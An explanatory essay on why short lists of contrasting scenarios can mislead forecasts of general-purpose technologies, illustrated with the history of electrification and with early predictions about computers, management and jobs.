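# How sets of discrete scenarios can mislead forecasts of general-purpose technologies

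## What are scenario sets and general-purpose technologies?

A scenario describes one possible future, usually as a story that combines several features. A scenario set is a short list of contrasting scenarios offered as the futures to consider. Planners began writing scenarios for nuclear strategy in the 1950s and have since written them for oil, climate, consumer markets and general-purpose technologies. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Electricity, computers and the internet are the usual examples, and forecasters now commonly add AI.

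A scenario set can suit a general-purpose technology badly because the technology may produce the outcomes of two opposing scenarios at once. Suppose a forecaster in 1890 had to choose between two futures for electricity: "the technology centralises power" and "the technology decentralises power". A steam-driven factory of the time had its own engine, which turned a central drive shaft that drove the machines. Electricity centralised the generation of power by moving it out of many such factories and into stations that served whole districts over transmission lines. Inside the factory, it decentralised power. As Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey explain in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a separate motor on each machine replaced the shaft, so owners no longer had to crowd the most power-hungry machines close to it. They could arrange the machines in the order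 of the work.

Both futures came true, each in a different part of the system. This is a mixed outcome, meaning a future that matches one scenario in some respects and another in others. The forecaster should arguably have asked what the technology would centralise and where, but the short, memorable titles in a scenario set make that question easy to skip.

### What a scenario is, and where the method came from

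There is no agreed definition of a scenario. Bishop, Hines and Collins, in *The current state of scenario development*, counted more than two dozen definitions in the literature, then defined a scenario as a description of a possible future state, a story of how such a state might come about, or both. The psychologist Helmut Jungermann looked for what the definitions had in common. According to Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, he found that a scenario is hypothetical and selective, since it presents only one possible state among others. It has a starting point, an end point and a limited number of causally connected events between them.

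A scenario describes something that could happen, whereas a forecast makes a stronger claim about what will happen or how likely various outcomes are. British energy policy moved from a forecast to scenarios within about a year, as Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues describe in *Energy scenario choices*. In 1978 the Department of Energy published a single forecast, made by extrapolating 2 per cent economic growth and rising energy prices. A research institute and the campaign group Friends of the Earth responded with futures in which the country used far less energy. In 1979 the department published two cases, one with 2 per cent growth and one with 3 per cent, and warned that they were not predictions. Trutnevyte and colleagues date the move from forecasts to scenarios across energy research to the 1980s.

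The modern method goes back to Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research group that grew out of a US Air Force project. Kahn was RAND's expert on Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the chance of an outcome by playing a process out many times at random. He gave the example of estimating the odds of winning at solitaire by dealing a thousand games and counting the wins. Such estimates are reliable only if the simulation uses the right rules. According to *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann distinguished in the mid-1950s between "statistical uncertainty", which arises from random fluctuation and can be handled mathematically, and "real uncertainty", which arises because people start from different assumptions and want different things. For example, simulating more wars would not settle how a government ought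 to weigh civilian against military lives. For real uncertainty, Kahn proposed "what if?" stories, pushed as far as plausibility would allow.

Kahn left RAND in 1961, founded the Hudson Institute, and applied the method to social and economic questions. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events used to work out how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

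Corporate planners soon changed the form of scenarios. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) traces the change to Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Shell, who replaced Kahn's sequence of steps with alternative end states. Wilson's team described four futures for the American consumer market in 1980 and gave them intuitive probabilities. Wack's team described two futures for world oil and refused to assign probabilities. A chain of events with decision points encourages readers to ask where one could intervene, whereas a set of end states for the same date encourages them to ask which one will happen. That second question has a good answer only if the end states cannot overlap.

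### How planners build a set

The best-known method for building a scenario set crosses two uncertainties to get four futures. Bradfield describes the steps, following Kees van der Heijden's version. The planners first find out what worries the people who will use the scenarios, and fix a year to look ahead to. They brainstorm a long list of driving forces and group related ones into clusters. They then rate each cluster by how predictable it is and how much it matters, and keep the "critical uncertainties", which are both unpredictable and important. From these they pick two that do not move together and draw them as crossed axes, with an extreme at each end. Each of the four quadrants becomes the basis of a scenario. For a new technology, one axis might run from slow to fast adoption and the other from a few owners to many.

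According to Bradfield, planners like the square because its axes link the stories to one another and settle how many there should be, which is always four. Planners therefore get four stories on any subject, without having to establish that the technology has four likely futures. The choice of axes is also open to doubt. A group can easily leave out forces it knows little about, and when the researchers van 't Klooster and van Asselt observed planners at work, they found that the axes came more from negotiation within the group than from deep analysis.

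Morphological analysis is a more general method, and Bishop and colleagues treat the four-way square as a special case of it. The planner lists any number of uncertainties as columns, writes the possible states of each one below it, and combines one state from each column to make a scenario. Two uncertainties with two states each give 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, but five uncertainties with three states each give 3⁵ = 243. Software can remove self-contradictory combinations, but the planner still has to choose a handful of the rest, because readers cannot hold many more than seven futures in mind at once. Some exercises keep more. For example, a 1994 study of renewable energy for the British government combined three ways of discounting future costs with six sets of conditions, such as high oil prices or heightened environmental concern, and reported on 18 scenarios.

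The simplest kind of scenario set varies one quantity and gives a low, a middle and a high case. Climate assessments do this with emissions, sometimes adding a worst case. Each case may be an exact path, drawn as a line on a chart, but the real path will almost certainly run between or outside the lines. The cases can instead be bands that together cover the whole range, so that every possible value falls in one of them. Bishop and colleagues describe a simulation method from the Battelle Memorial Institute that uses bands. It divides the range of each variable into high, medium and low, and gives each part a starting probability.

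### When a list can carry probabilities

The difference between lines and bands reflects a more general requirement, that the items on a list be mutually exclusive and exhaustive. They are mutually exclusive if at most one can come true, and exhaustive if at least one must. For tomorrow's weather at a single rain gauge, "less than a millimetre of rain" and "a millimetre or more" are exclusive and exhaustive. "Hot and dry" and "cold and wet" are exclusive but not exhaustive, since the day could be cold and dry. "Wet" and "windy" are not exclusive, since the day could be both. "It rains tomorrow" and "it stays dry tomorrow" are exclusive for one gauge but not for a whole country, since both come true if Glasgow is wet and Kent is dry.

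Probabilities add up to 100 per cent only over a list that passes both tests. The probability tree, another technique in the survey by Bishop and colleagues, passes them by construction. Each event either happens or does not, the probability of reaching a given end is the product of the probabilities along the branches leading to it, and the ends sum to 100 per cent because the future has to arrive at exactly one of them. The two electricity futures do not pass. Let A be "power centralises somewhere important" and B be "power decentralises somewhere important". The rule for two events that may overlap is

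P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

and the left-hand side cannot exceed 1. A forecaster who gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.6 has made no mistake. The two figures simply imply a chance of at least 0.3 that both happen. Now suppose that a questionnaire offers A and B as rivals and asks for figures that sum to 100. Scaled down in proportion, the answers become 54 and 46, and the forecaster's belief that both may happen has disappeared from the record. A list of four items (A only, B only, both, neither) would have kept it.

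How much overlap between scenarios matters depends on how people use the set. Kahn wanted to provoke thought, and overlap does no harm there, because two stories can share half their features and still make a planner question a habit. Overlap also does little harm when someone is testing a plan. An electricity company can learn something by testing whether a new power station would be profitable under high fuel prices, and again under strict pollution rules, even though both conditions may occur together and would be worth testing together too. But if people assign probabilities to the scenarios, the set has to be exclusive and exhaustive or the arithmetic is wrong. The main criticism of scenario sets for general-purpose technologies is about this use of probabilities.

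It is often unclear whether a set of scenarios carries probabilities. Parson (2008), in *Useful global-change scenarios*, complains that the teams who write emissions scenarios present a few of them without probabilities, call them "all plausible", and decline to say even whether emissions are likelier to fall in the middle of the range than at its ends. Parson accepts that probabilities are out of reach for complex narrative scenarios. He finds the refusal much harder to defend for a measurable quantity such as emissions, because choosing which paths are plausible enough to publish already involves judging their likelihood. Readers who get no probabilities may well supply their own, and an obvious guess is that all the scenarios are equally likely.

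### What makes a technology general-purpose

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the term "general-purpose technology" into growth economics with their 1995 paper *General Purpose Technologies*. In their account, such a technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, becomes better and cheaper for its users over time, and makes further invention easier in the sectors that adopt it.

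These marks give some reason to expect late effects. If much of the benefit comes from further inventions, it has to wait for people to make them, and the technology itself is usually crude at first. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, a History News Network article on the work of the economic historian Paul David. Factories first needed further inventions, including a separate motor for each machine, and then a new floor layout.

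The same marks give reason to expect heterogeneous effects, which differ in size or direction between sectors, places or groups of people. A hospital and a steelworks need different inventions before they can make good use of electricity, and these need not arrive in the same decade or do the same things. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the spread of electric power through manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost to productivity, and gains that varied widely between economies.

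General-purpose technologies are expected to have late and uneven effects, but such effects are not part of the definition. Some economists do include a long-lasting effect on the whole economy in the definition. Bekar and colleagues object that one could then never ask whether such technologies always have that effect, and they offer lasers as a counterexample. Lasers are used in shops, hospitals and observatories and have made many new things possible, but they fitted into the existing economy without causing great upheaval. On their reading, only the early formal models made a slowdown or a surge in productivity inevitable.

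Historians have doubted whether general-purpose technologies form a coherent category. Alexander Field, whom Bekar and colleagues treat as the representative critic, argues that the number of uses a technology has is a poor guide to its economic importance. His examples are the cotton gin, which had a single purpose but arguably large effects on total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital, the usual measure of technology's contribution to growth), and the felt-tipped pen, which has many purposes but hardly any effect. Field also asks whether the histories of steam, electricity and information technology are similar enough to share one label.

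Bekar and colleagues reply by replacing the three marks with six characteristics, including a wide range of uses, a crude beginning, and the absence of close substitutes. The last excludes the pen, which a pencil can replace. They concede that other technologies, such as the cotton gin, can have effects as large as those of general-purpose technologies, but hold that this is no objection to a category defined by what a technology is like and how it connects with others. They also concede that the category has blurred edges, since general-purpose technologies differ from the rest by degree, and any scheme that sorts a continuum into "discrete and mutually exclusive boxes" will have doubtful cases at the boundary. The electronic computer plainly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but nobody can name the year.

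This seems to answer the examples of the pen and the gin, but Field's question about the separate histories is harder to dismiss, at least for forecasters. Bekar and colleagues respond that the category has proved useful in models of growth, and a theorist can leave out most of what distinguishes steam from computing and still learn something. But a forecaster who uses one technology's past to predict another's future needs the two to be more alike than that. The dispute over which technologies belong in the category matters less here, because even scholars who list only two or three since the industrial revolution include steam and electrification and usually, with more hesitation, information technology.

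## What did forecasters expect of electricity, and what happened?

Between the 1880s and the 1930s, nobody writing about the future of electricity drew up a scenario set, because the method did not yet exist. Most of these writers were arguing for the future they wanted. Some hoped for small workshops and revived villages, while others planned great central systems. These two visions look like rivals, and we can use the history to judge whether it makes sense to ask which one came true. We cannot use it to judge how a modern planning team would have done.

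### Small workshops or great systems

Peter Kropotkin, a Russian anarchist living in England, made the case for small workshops in essays of 1888–90, which became a book in 1898. Kropotkin (1912), in *Fields, Factories and Workshops*, argued that a central station could distribute power to scattered workshops by wire. This would remove the advantage that defenders of the factory claimed for it, that a large steam engine produced a horsepower more cheaply than a small one. He thought small trades usually failed because a factory owner bought materials and sold goods on better terms than an isolated artisan could get, and that co-operatives could close that gap. He expected industry to scatter across the countryside and workers to divide their time between workshop and field. He made exceptions for ironworks, mines and the building of ocean steamers, which need hundreds or thousands of people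 in one place.

In the preface to the 1912 edition, Kropotkin checked his forecasts and declared them confirmed, but his evidence supported a milder claim. He reported that electric power had given small industries "a new impulse" and that they were growing alongside the large centralised factories, which were growing too. By his count, Belgium in 1896 had about 565,000 industrial workers, excluding those in coal mines and one-person or family workshops, and nearly half of them worked in establishments with fewer than fifty people.

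Henry Ford wanted to decentralize power generation as well as manufacturing. According to Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, he argued in the early 1920s that streams made better transmission lines than wires, and he converted old mills near Detroit into small factories that made car parts. The best-known was a valve plant at Northville. In *Henry Ford on Decentralization in Business*, extracts from a 1926 book, Ford reported that 306 men there made 150,000 valves a day at a cost of 3½ cents each, against 8 cents at his main Highland Park factory, and that they could take leave to work their farms. But he admitted that after seven years the plant was only then getting its water turbine. The village factories would probably have shown a loss if he had counted unused property and unfinished projects, and their parts still went to his giant assembly plants.

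In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), the historian and critic Lewis Mumford argued that small plants with electric motors could compete technically with large ones for the first time since the steam engine, whether the current came from local turbines or a central station. He thought even a domestic grain mill might make sense again. It would be less efficient than the huge flour mills of Minneapolis, but a household could grind wholemeal flour as needed, so it wouldn't spoil. *A Fork in the Road*, an essay from the anarchist think tank C4SS, quotes these passages at length.

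The advocates of large systems were mostly people who built or planned them. Samuel Insull ran the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison. In an 1898 speech, he proposed that each company have an exclusive franchise and that the state control its rates in return, according to Knowledge Problem's *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities*. He expected the security of a franchise to lower the cost of borrowing, and so the price of power. Murray (1921) planned a system for the whole north-eastern seaboard in the government survey *A Superpower System for the Region Between Boston and Washington*, with stations of 60,000 to 300,000 kilowatts connected by high-voltage lines. In 1922 he called superpower "the only logical answer" to the question of national power policy, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Superpower Electric System Most Efficient*.

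Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, proposed another large system, Giant Power, in 1925. Enormous power stations at the western coal mines would supply the industrial east of the state, and branch lines would serve small towns and farms along the way. Pinchot expected the system, despite its size, to reverse the concentration of industry and empty the slums, provided that the public regulated or owned it. Otherwise, he warned, a private monopoly would spread across the country like an "evil spider".

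Pinchot therefore belongs on both sides. So does Kropotkin, whose independent workshops could draw their current from a central station, and Mumford accepted either central or small-scale generation. Of the writers on the village side, only Ford in the early 1920s wanted small-scale generation on principle. Classifying each writer under "centralises" or "decentralises" would leave out most of what they predicted.

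### A motor on each machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drive shafts of a steam-powered factory, which ran the length of each floor under the ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to the machines below, which stood in rows parallel to them. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop work in the whole building.

American manufacturers first used electricity to drive machinery in about 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s some began to divide the shafting into shorter lengths, each with its own motor and group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in all. The last step, which engineers called unit drive, was to give each machine its own motor and remove the shafts.

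According to Devine, electric motors made up under 5 per cent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and about 78 per cent in 1929. These figures cover every arrangement, including motors that turned old shafts. Nobody collected figures for unit drive alone. Devine infers that unit drive became the usual form only after the First World War, because engineers were still defending group drive in 1926 and toolmakers were slow to design machines around a motor.

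The gain came from the new freedom of layout, which also let owners run cranes along the ceiling and bring in daylight where the shafts had been. Fuel savings were too small to explain the change, because fuel or purchased electricity usually made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports of 20 to 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Those reports probably overstate the gain, because they came from early adopters who chose to describe their results.

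Paul David made the delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared it with the slow effect of computers on productivity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay largely to old factories, full of shafts, that still worked. Their owners had little reason to scrap them until cheaper utility power and the investment boom of the 1920s made new plants worthwhile. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades, grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929.

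David and Wright attribute that surge to both the new electrified factories and changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time, and industrial wages, relative to general prices, rose to 50 to 70 per cent above their level a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer.

Their figures also show that the surge was broad within manufacturing, with faster growth in 13 of 14 major industry groups, but uneven between sectors. Over the decade, total factor productivity rose by 76 per cent in manufacturing, 41 per cent in mining and only 14 per cent in farming. In their five-country comparison, Ristuccia and Solomou found no general boost from electric power, so even the breadth of the American surge may have depended a good deal on American conditions.

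Kropotkin and Mumford were right that electricity would free machines from the central engine. This helped small firms, many of which had been renting shaft power along with floor space in large buildings and could now buy current from a utility. But it also helped large firms, which no longer had to carry power mechanically across a huge site. Devine notes that as electric drive spread, engineering journals began to describe very large factories.

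### Power stations

Power generation did centralise, though later than the use of electricity in factories might suggest. From 1899 to 1909, factories themselves generated the current for 60 to 70 per cent of their motor capacity, and their steam-powered generating capacity grew nearly a hundredfold. Someone judging the forecasts in 1909 could reasonably have concluded that electrification meant a private power plant for every large factory.

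Utilities supplied 36 per cent of factory motor capacity in 1909 and 57 per cent in 1919. After about 1914 they had more generating capacity than all other industrial establishments combined. Devine attributes this shift to several developments that reinforced one another. Alternating current let a station serve distant customers, and the steam turbine made large stations much cheaper per unit of power. Companies needed many customers to use the output of such large stations, so Insull bought up small utilities and merged their markets, while Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and installed them free of charge.

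Politics also mattered. State after state adopted the kind of regulation Insull had proposed, which, according to David and Wright, helped utilities escape control by town governments. Holding companies came to run regional networks, which was close to what Pinchot had feared, and his own plan never went ahead.

### Homes and farms

Pinchot told Pennsylvania's legislators that electricity would give the housewife light, cooking and appliances, and give the farmer power for milking, cutting feed and sawing wood. He was right about the uses, but farms got electricity much later than houses in town. According to the Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States*, about 35 per cent of American homes had electric service in 1920 and 68 per cent in 1930. About 10 per cent of farm homes had it in 1930, and the share passed three-quarters only around 1950.

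Private utilities had little reason to rush into rural areas, because running long lines to scattered customers was less profitable than serving towns. Rural service spread quickly only after the federal government created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 and the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935. The delay was a particular problem for the village vision, because its advocates expected electricity to revive the countryside, which was the last place to get it.

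Electricity brought small-scale production into the home, much as Mumford imagined, but probably not in the form that those who predicted domestic workshops had hoped for. It produced nothing for sale, and the housewives who did the work were not paid. Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of technology, argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household appliances reduced drudgery without giving housewives much more free time. Standards of cleanliness rose, and housewives took over work that servants, husbands and children had once done. Many families had sent their washing to a commercial laundry or a washerwoman, for example, and the electric washing machine brought it back into the house.

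### Who gained and who lost

Goldin and Katz (1998), in *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity*, found that American manufacturing industries that relied more on purchased electricity in the early twentieth century tended to employ better-educated and better-paid production workers. One likely reason is that motors replaced unskilled labourers in hauling and carrying, while the new machinery required people who could set it up and maintain it.

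Such a correlation could mean that electricity changed the workforce or that skilled industries adopted it sooner. Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, addressed the equivalent problem for places. They followed American counties from 1910 to 1940 and used each area's potential for hydroelectric power to predict where high-voltage lines would go, since local industry does not determine rivers and slopes. Electrification raised the share of workers who operated machines and lowered the share who farmed, roughly the opposite of what Kropotkin and Ford had hoped for.

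*Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2020) found that the later spread of the grid to rural counties increased farm employment and farm population at first. In the long run, remote counties with early access expanded their farming, whereas counties near large cities gained population and lost farm jobs. The two studies are compatible because they cover different periods and different ways of using power. Electricity draws people off the land when it brings a factory to a county, but makes farming a better living when it reaches the farm itself. A forecaster asked whether electricity would be good or bad for farm employment could have been right with either answer, depending on the county and the decade.

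Some of the losers worked in coal mining, which supplied the power stations. According to an article of about 1938 in the Virginia Quarterly Review, generating a kilowatt-hour took seven pounds of coal before the First World War and less than one pound in the best plants by the late 1930s. The president of the Pittsburgh Coal Company told a Senate committee that this efficiency was one cause of the collapse of mining. He had an interest in the matter, and the Depression was surely another cause, but the improvement that helped consumers did hurt miners.

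### How each vision scored

The table compares the two visions with what happened in the United States by about 1950. The verdicts are rough, and some cells are blank because the writers made no clear forecast.

| Domain | What happened | Small workshops and villages | Great central systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating power | Utilities took over from factories' own plants, mostly after 1909 | Ford wrong; Kropotkin and Mumford had allowed for central stations | Right |
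| Driving machines | Separate motors replaced shafts | Right | – |
| Size of factories | Small firms gained cheap power, and very large factories spread too | Half right | Pinchot wrong to expect dispersal |
| Cities and villages | Industry and people stayed concentrated in cities | Wrong | Pinchot wrong |
| Homes | Most had power by 1930; goods for sale still came mainly from factories | Mostly wrong | Right about supply |
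| Farms | Most waited until the late 1930s or the 1940s | Wrong about timing | Pinchot right about uses and the need for political action |

Electricity did not bring back the village, and there is a strong case that the large systems simply won. Electric lifts, street lighting and underground railways helped cities grow denser, and Invention & Technology concludes that people with a stake in the cities and the large factories adapted electricity to their own ends. C4SS's *A Wrong Turn* clearly favors the small workshops, but concedes that mass production absorbed the electric motor and that the alternative survived only in enclaves such as the industrial districts of northern Italy. American Heritage concludes that Ford's village factories failed.

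But the reply works only if one considers cities and ownership more important than what happened on the factory floor. For someone forecasting productivity, giving each machine its own motor was arguably the most important development, and "large systems win" does not predict it. An investor with that forecast would have done well to buy shares in utilities, but the forecast would not have explained why factories built in the 1920s were so much better than those built in 1900.

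Kropotkin also has a partial defence, because his forecast was largely conditional. He expected industry to scatter once workers had organised their own buying and selling, and for the most part they never did. The failure of the villages therefore does not refute his claim about what electric power made technically possible. But a forecaster who can always appeal to an unmet condition is hard to prove wrong, and the failure does count against Kropotkin's confidence that the social change was coming.

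Hindsight is a more serious worry, because anyone can produce a mixed outcome by dividing the world finely enough after the event. But the distinction between generating power and using it was already available in 1891. According to Devine, the engineer H. C. Spaulding complained that year that manufacturers saw electricity only as a way to bring power to the factory and had missed its use for distributing power inside. A forecaster who had read him could have asked about the two separately while electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of factory drive.

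## What did forecasters expect of computers, and what happened?

Early writers on business computers tried to predict more often than writers on electricity had, and they tended to frame each question as a choice between two answers. Computers would either centralise management or decentralise it, and they would either destroy work or leave plenty of it. Researchers then spent some thirty years testing the predictions about centralisation, so we know a good deal about the outcome.

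### Would computers centralise management?

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler started the dispute with "Management in the 1980s", a 1958 article in the Harvard Business Review. *Computer based Information Systems and Managers' Work* lists their three main predictions. Top managers would do even more of the planning and innovating. Companies would employ far fewer middle managers, and most of those who remained would do routine work. Top managers would control middle managers much as Taylorism, Frederick Taylor's system of standardising manual work, had let middle managers control the workers below them. Leavitt and Whisler compared the resulting organisation chart to a football balanced on the point of a church bell.

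The prediction was based on the view that middle managers mostly carry reports up and orders down, which a computer could do instead. Opponents replied that middle managers also negotiate and make decisions, and that companies would need more of them to interpret the large amount of information computers would produce.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, reviewed sixteen studies of how computers affected the number of middle managers. Seven pointed to fewer and nine to more, though about half of the sixteen measured something related, such as where people made decisions, instead of the number of managers. Whisler's own study of 19 insurance companies found that computers had removed levels of management and moved decisions upwards. A survey of 254 city, county and state governments found additional levels of management and more delegation.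 At one shoe manufacturer, clerical staff fell by 17 per cent and managerial staff rose by more than 22 per cent after computers were introduced.

Some of this disagreement came from the choice of organisations to study. In *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, Zannetos and Sertel (1970) pointed out that Whisler and others had done most of their research in insurance. Insurers sold standard policies and discouraged staff from departing from central procedures. They had always wanted tight central control, and the computer let them process enough data to achieve it. A finding from insurance is therefore weak evidence about a company whose branches face changing local conditions.

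Researchers also disagreed about what centralisation meant. Whisler measured it partly by the share of salaries that went to the highest-ranking managers. In one company that was deliberately delegating authority to its divisions, his measure showed the divisions becoming more centralised. Zannetos and Sertel doubted the measure but acknowledged that it could be right. Division heads may have gained authority from both head office and their own subordinates. The company as a whole would then have decentralised while its divisions became more centralised.

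In *Computing and Organizations*, Attewell and Rule (1984) reviewed the literature on computers at work and found the same pattern of mixed effects in several areas. Some case studies described clerical jobs that had lost their skilled content, while others described jobs that had lost only their drudgery. Attewell's own study of insurance found both, though upgrading was more common. Attewell and Rule observed that the case studies of management contradict one another only if we assume that computers must have a single effect. If several effects are possible, researchers need to find out what produces each one and how often it occurs. Attewell and Rule thought the existing studies could not show this, because few used representative samples of organisations.

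### Why the results pointed both ways

Researchers' best answer was that the effect depends on who controls the computers. A study of 110 New Jersey manufacturers found that more decisions tended to be made where the computers were installed, whether at the plant or at head office. Pinsonneault and Kraemer generalised from this. They argued that top managers who control computing can use it to cut middle management, most easily where middle managers do routine work, while middle managers who control it can automate the routine work and enlarge their own departments. Joey George and John King came to a similar view in *Examining the Computing and Centralization Debate* (1991). They doubted that the computer itself pushed authority in either direction, and gave more weight to how managers used it in organisations where power was already unequal.

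This explanation may have been fitted to the studies after their results were known. Pinsonneault and Kraemer's first test was also an easy one, since they looked for a highly centralised company and found what they expected there. At the company, a gas distributor they call Energy Inc., the number of middle managers fell from 173 to 155 between 1988 and 1991 while total staff rose from 1,318 to 1,397. They later ran a harder test on American city governments in *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997). Computing was associated with fewer middle managers where both computing decisions and other decisions were centralised, and with more where both were decentralised.

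Leavitt and Whisler were also arguably right, and their critics impatient. Their forecast was about the 1980s, and large companies did dismiss many middle managers late in that decade. But at Energy Inc., computers alone were not enough to cause such cuts. Most of the programs that later made the cuts possible were running before 1986, when deregulation exposed the company to competition. Top managers used them to cut middle management only when profits fell. To predict the cuts, a forecaster would have had to foresee the deregulation as well as the software.

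Leavitt had already qualified the forecast by the mid-1960s. In *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, Klahr and Leavitt wrote that middle managers had "not been swept away". They thought information was becoming centralised but saw less sign that decisions were, because a central store of data could also serve people lower down who wanted to decide more for themselves. They were separating two things that "centralise" had covered, much as Spaulding had separated generating electric power from distributing it inside the factory.

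Zannetos and Sertel made their forecast depend on why a company had delegated decisions in the first place. If head office understood the business but could not process all the figures, computers would centralise the company. If head office did not understand local conditions, and somebody on the spot had to experiment, computers might decentralise it further. They expected most firms to become a "mongrel" of the two, with a mixture that varied by level and by function. This was arguably the most useful forecast in the dispute, though it would have been hard to sum up in a scenario title.

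Later research points towards decentralisation, but not conclusively. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026), advances in information technology, better-educated workers and stronger competition all helped to push decisions down to lower levels, but some uses of AI to manage workers resemble Taylor's central control. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, studied the two technologies separately in American and European manufacturing firms. Software that gave people better information was associated with more autonomy for plant managers and workers, while networks that made it easier to consult headquarters were associated with less. Most firms bought both, so the overall effect of computers was partly the sum of two opposite effects.

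### Would computers destroy work?

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, writers and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum in March 1964. It described three revolutions, in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee expected cybernation to produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) pointed out that people need jobs to earn the income with which they buy goods, but cybernation increases output by replacing their labour. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income "as a matter of right", a phrase that Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* quotes with little sympathy.

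Congress set up a commission on automation that August. According to The New York Review of Books, unemployment was then about 5 per cent, above the 4 per cent that the government's economic advisers considered normal, and the commission's job was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow and the sociologist Daniel Bell.

In its February 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress argued that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2 per cent a year before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, though by only 2.5 per cent outside farming. That was an acceleration, but hardly the explosion the committee had described. The commission thought the government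 could keep unemployment low by making sure that demand grew as fast as the economy's capacity to produce.

The commission was right about the total number of jobs. Unemployment fell below 4 per cent in 1966. That alone was weak evidence, because a tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War were both raising demand, but the longer record is hard to dispute. About 69 million American civilians had jobs in 1964 and about 137 million did in 2000, by which time computers were in nearly every office.

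But the commission did expect some workers to lose their jobs and struggle to find others, and it recommended public employment for them and a serious look at a minimum income. The two documents were therefore closer on remedies than the labels "automation destroys work" and "automation does not destroy work" suggest. They differed mainly on the total amount of work, which turned out to be a poor guide to how particular kinds of worker fared.

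Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, explained why. A computer of that period could do a task if a programmer could write down the rules for it, so it substituted for people doing routine clerical tasks, such as bookkeeping, and routine manual ones, such as repetitive assembly. It made people who solved unfamiliar problems or dealt with other people more productive. It had little direct effect on manual work that required constant adjustment, such as cleaning a room. Using American data from 1960 to 1998, they found that industries which computerised faster moved further away from routine tasks and towards analysis and communication. The shift also appeared among workers with the same education and within single occupations, so a count of job titles would have missed part of it. AI forecasters later adopted this division of jobs into tasks.

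Their measures of tasks came largely from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government catalogue whose quality researchers had long disputed, as Attewell and Rule noted in 1984. Still, evidence on wages and employment fits the task account reasonably well. Goos and Manning (2007), in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, found that employment in Britain since 1975 had grown in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations, while clerical and skilled manual jobs in the middle had declined. Economists call this pattern job polarisation and have also found it in the United States and much of western Europe. The task account roughly predicts it, because routine tasks were common in the middle of the pay scale. Trade and the decline of unions may also explain some of it.

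A forecaster who gave "mass unemployment" a low probability in 1964 would have scored well, but could still have advised a young person to become a bookkeeper, without foreseeing that computers would take over much of that work.

### Where the productivity gains appeared

The commission had worried that productivity would grow too fast for demand to keep up, but productivity growth slowed from the early 1970s. In 1987 Solow, by then a critic of grand claims about a new industrial age, wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox, and David's comparison with the dynamo was one response to it.

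Oliner and Sichel offered a plainer one in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994). Computers were everywhere, but they made up only about 2 per cent of the American capital stock, which was too little to move the total very much. The reasoning comes from growth accounting, which divides growth in output per hour as follows:

growth in output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + gains from a more skilled workforce + growth in total factor productivity.

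One can split the first term by type of capital. Suppose computers account for 1 per cent of national income and their stock per hour worked grows by 20 per cent a year. They then add 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which other changes can easily hide. If their share of income rises to 3 per cent while the stock grows at the same rate, they add 0.6 points, which other changes would not easily hide.

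In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) found that growth in American output per hour rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. They attributed about two-thirds of the increase to information technology, partly because companies used more of it and partly because the making of computers and the chips inside them improved rapidly.

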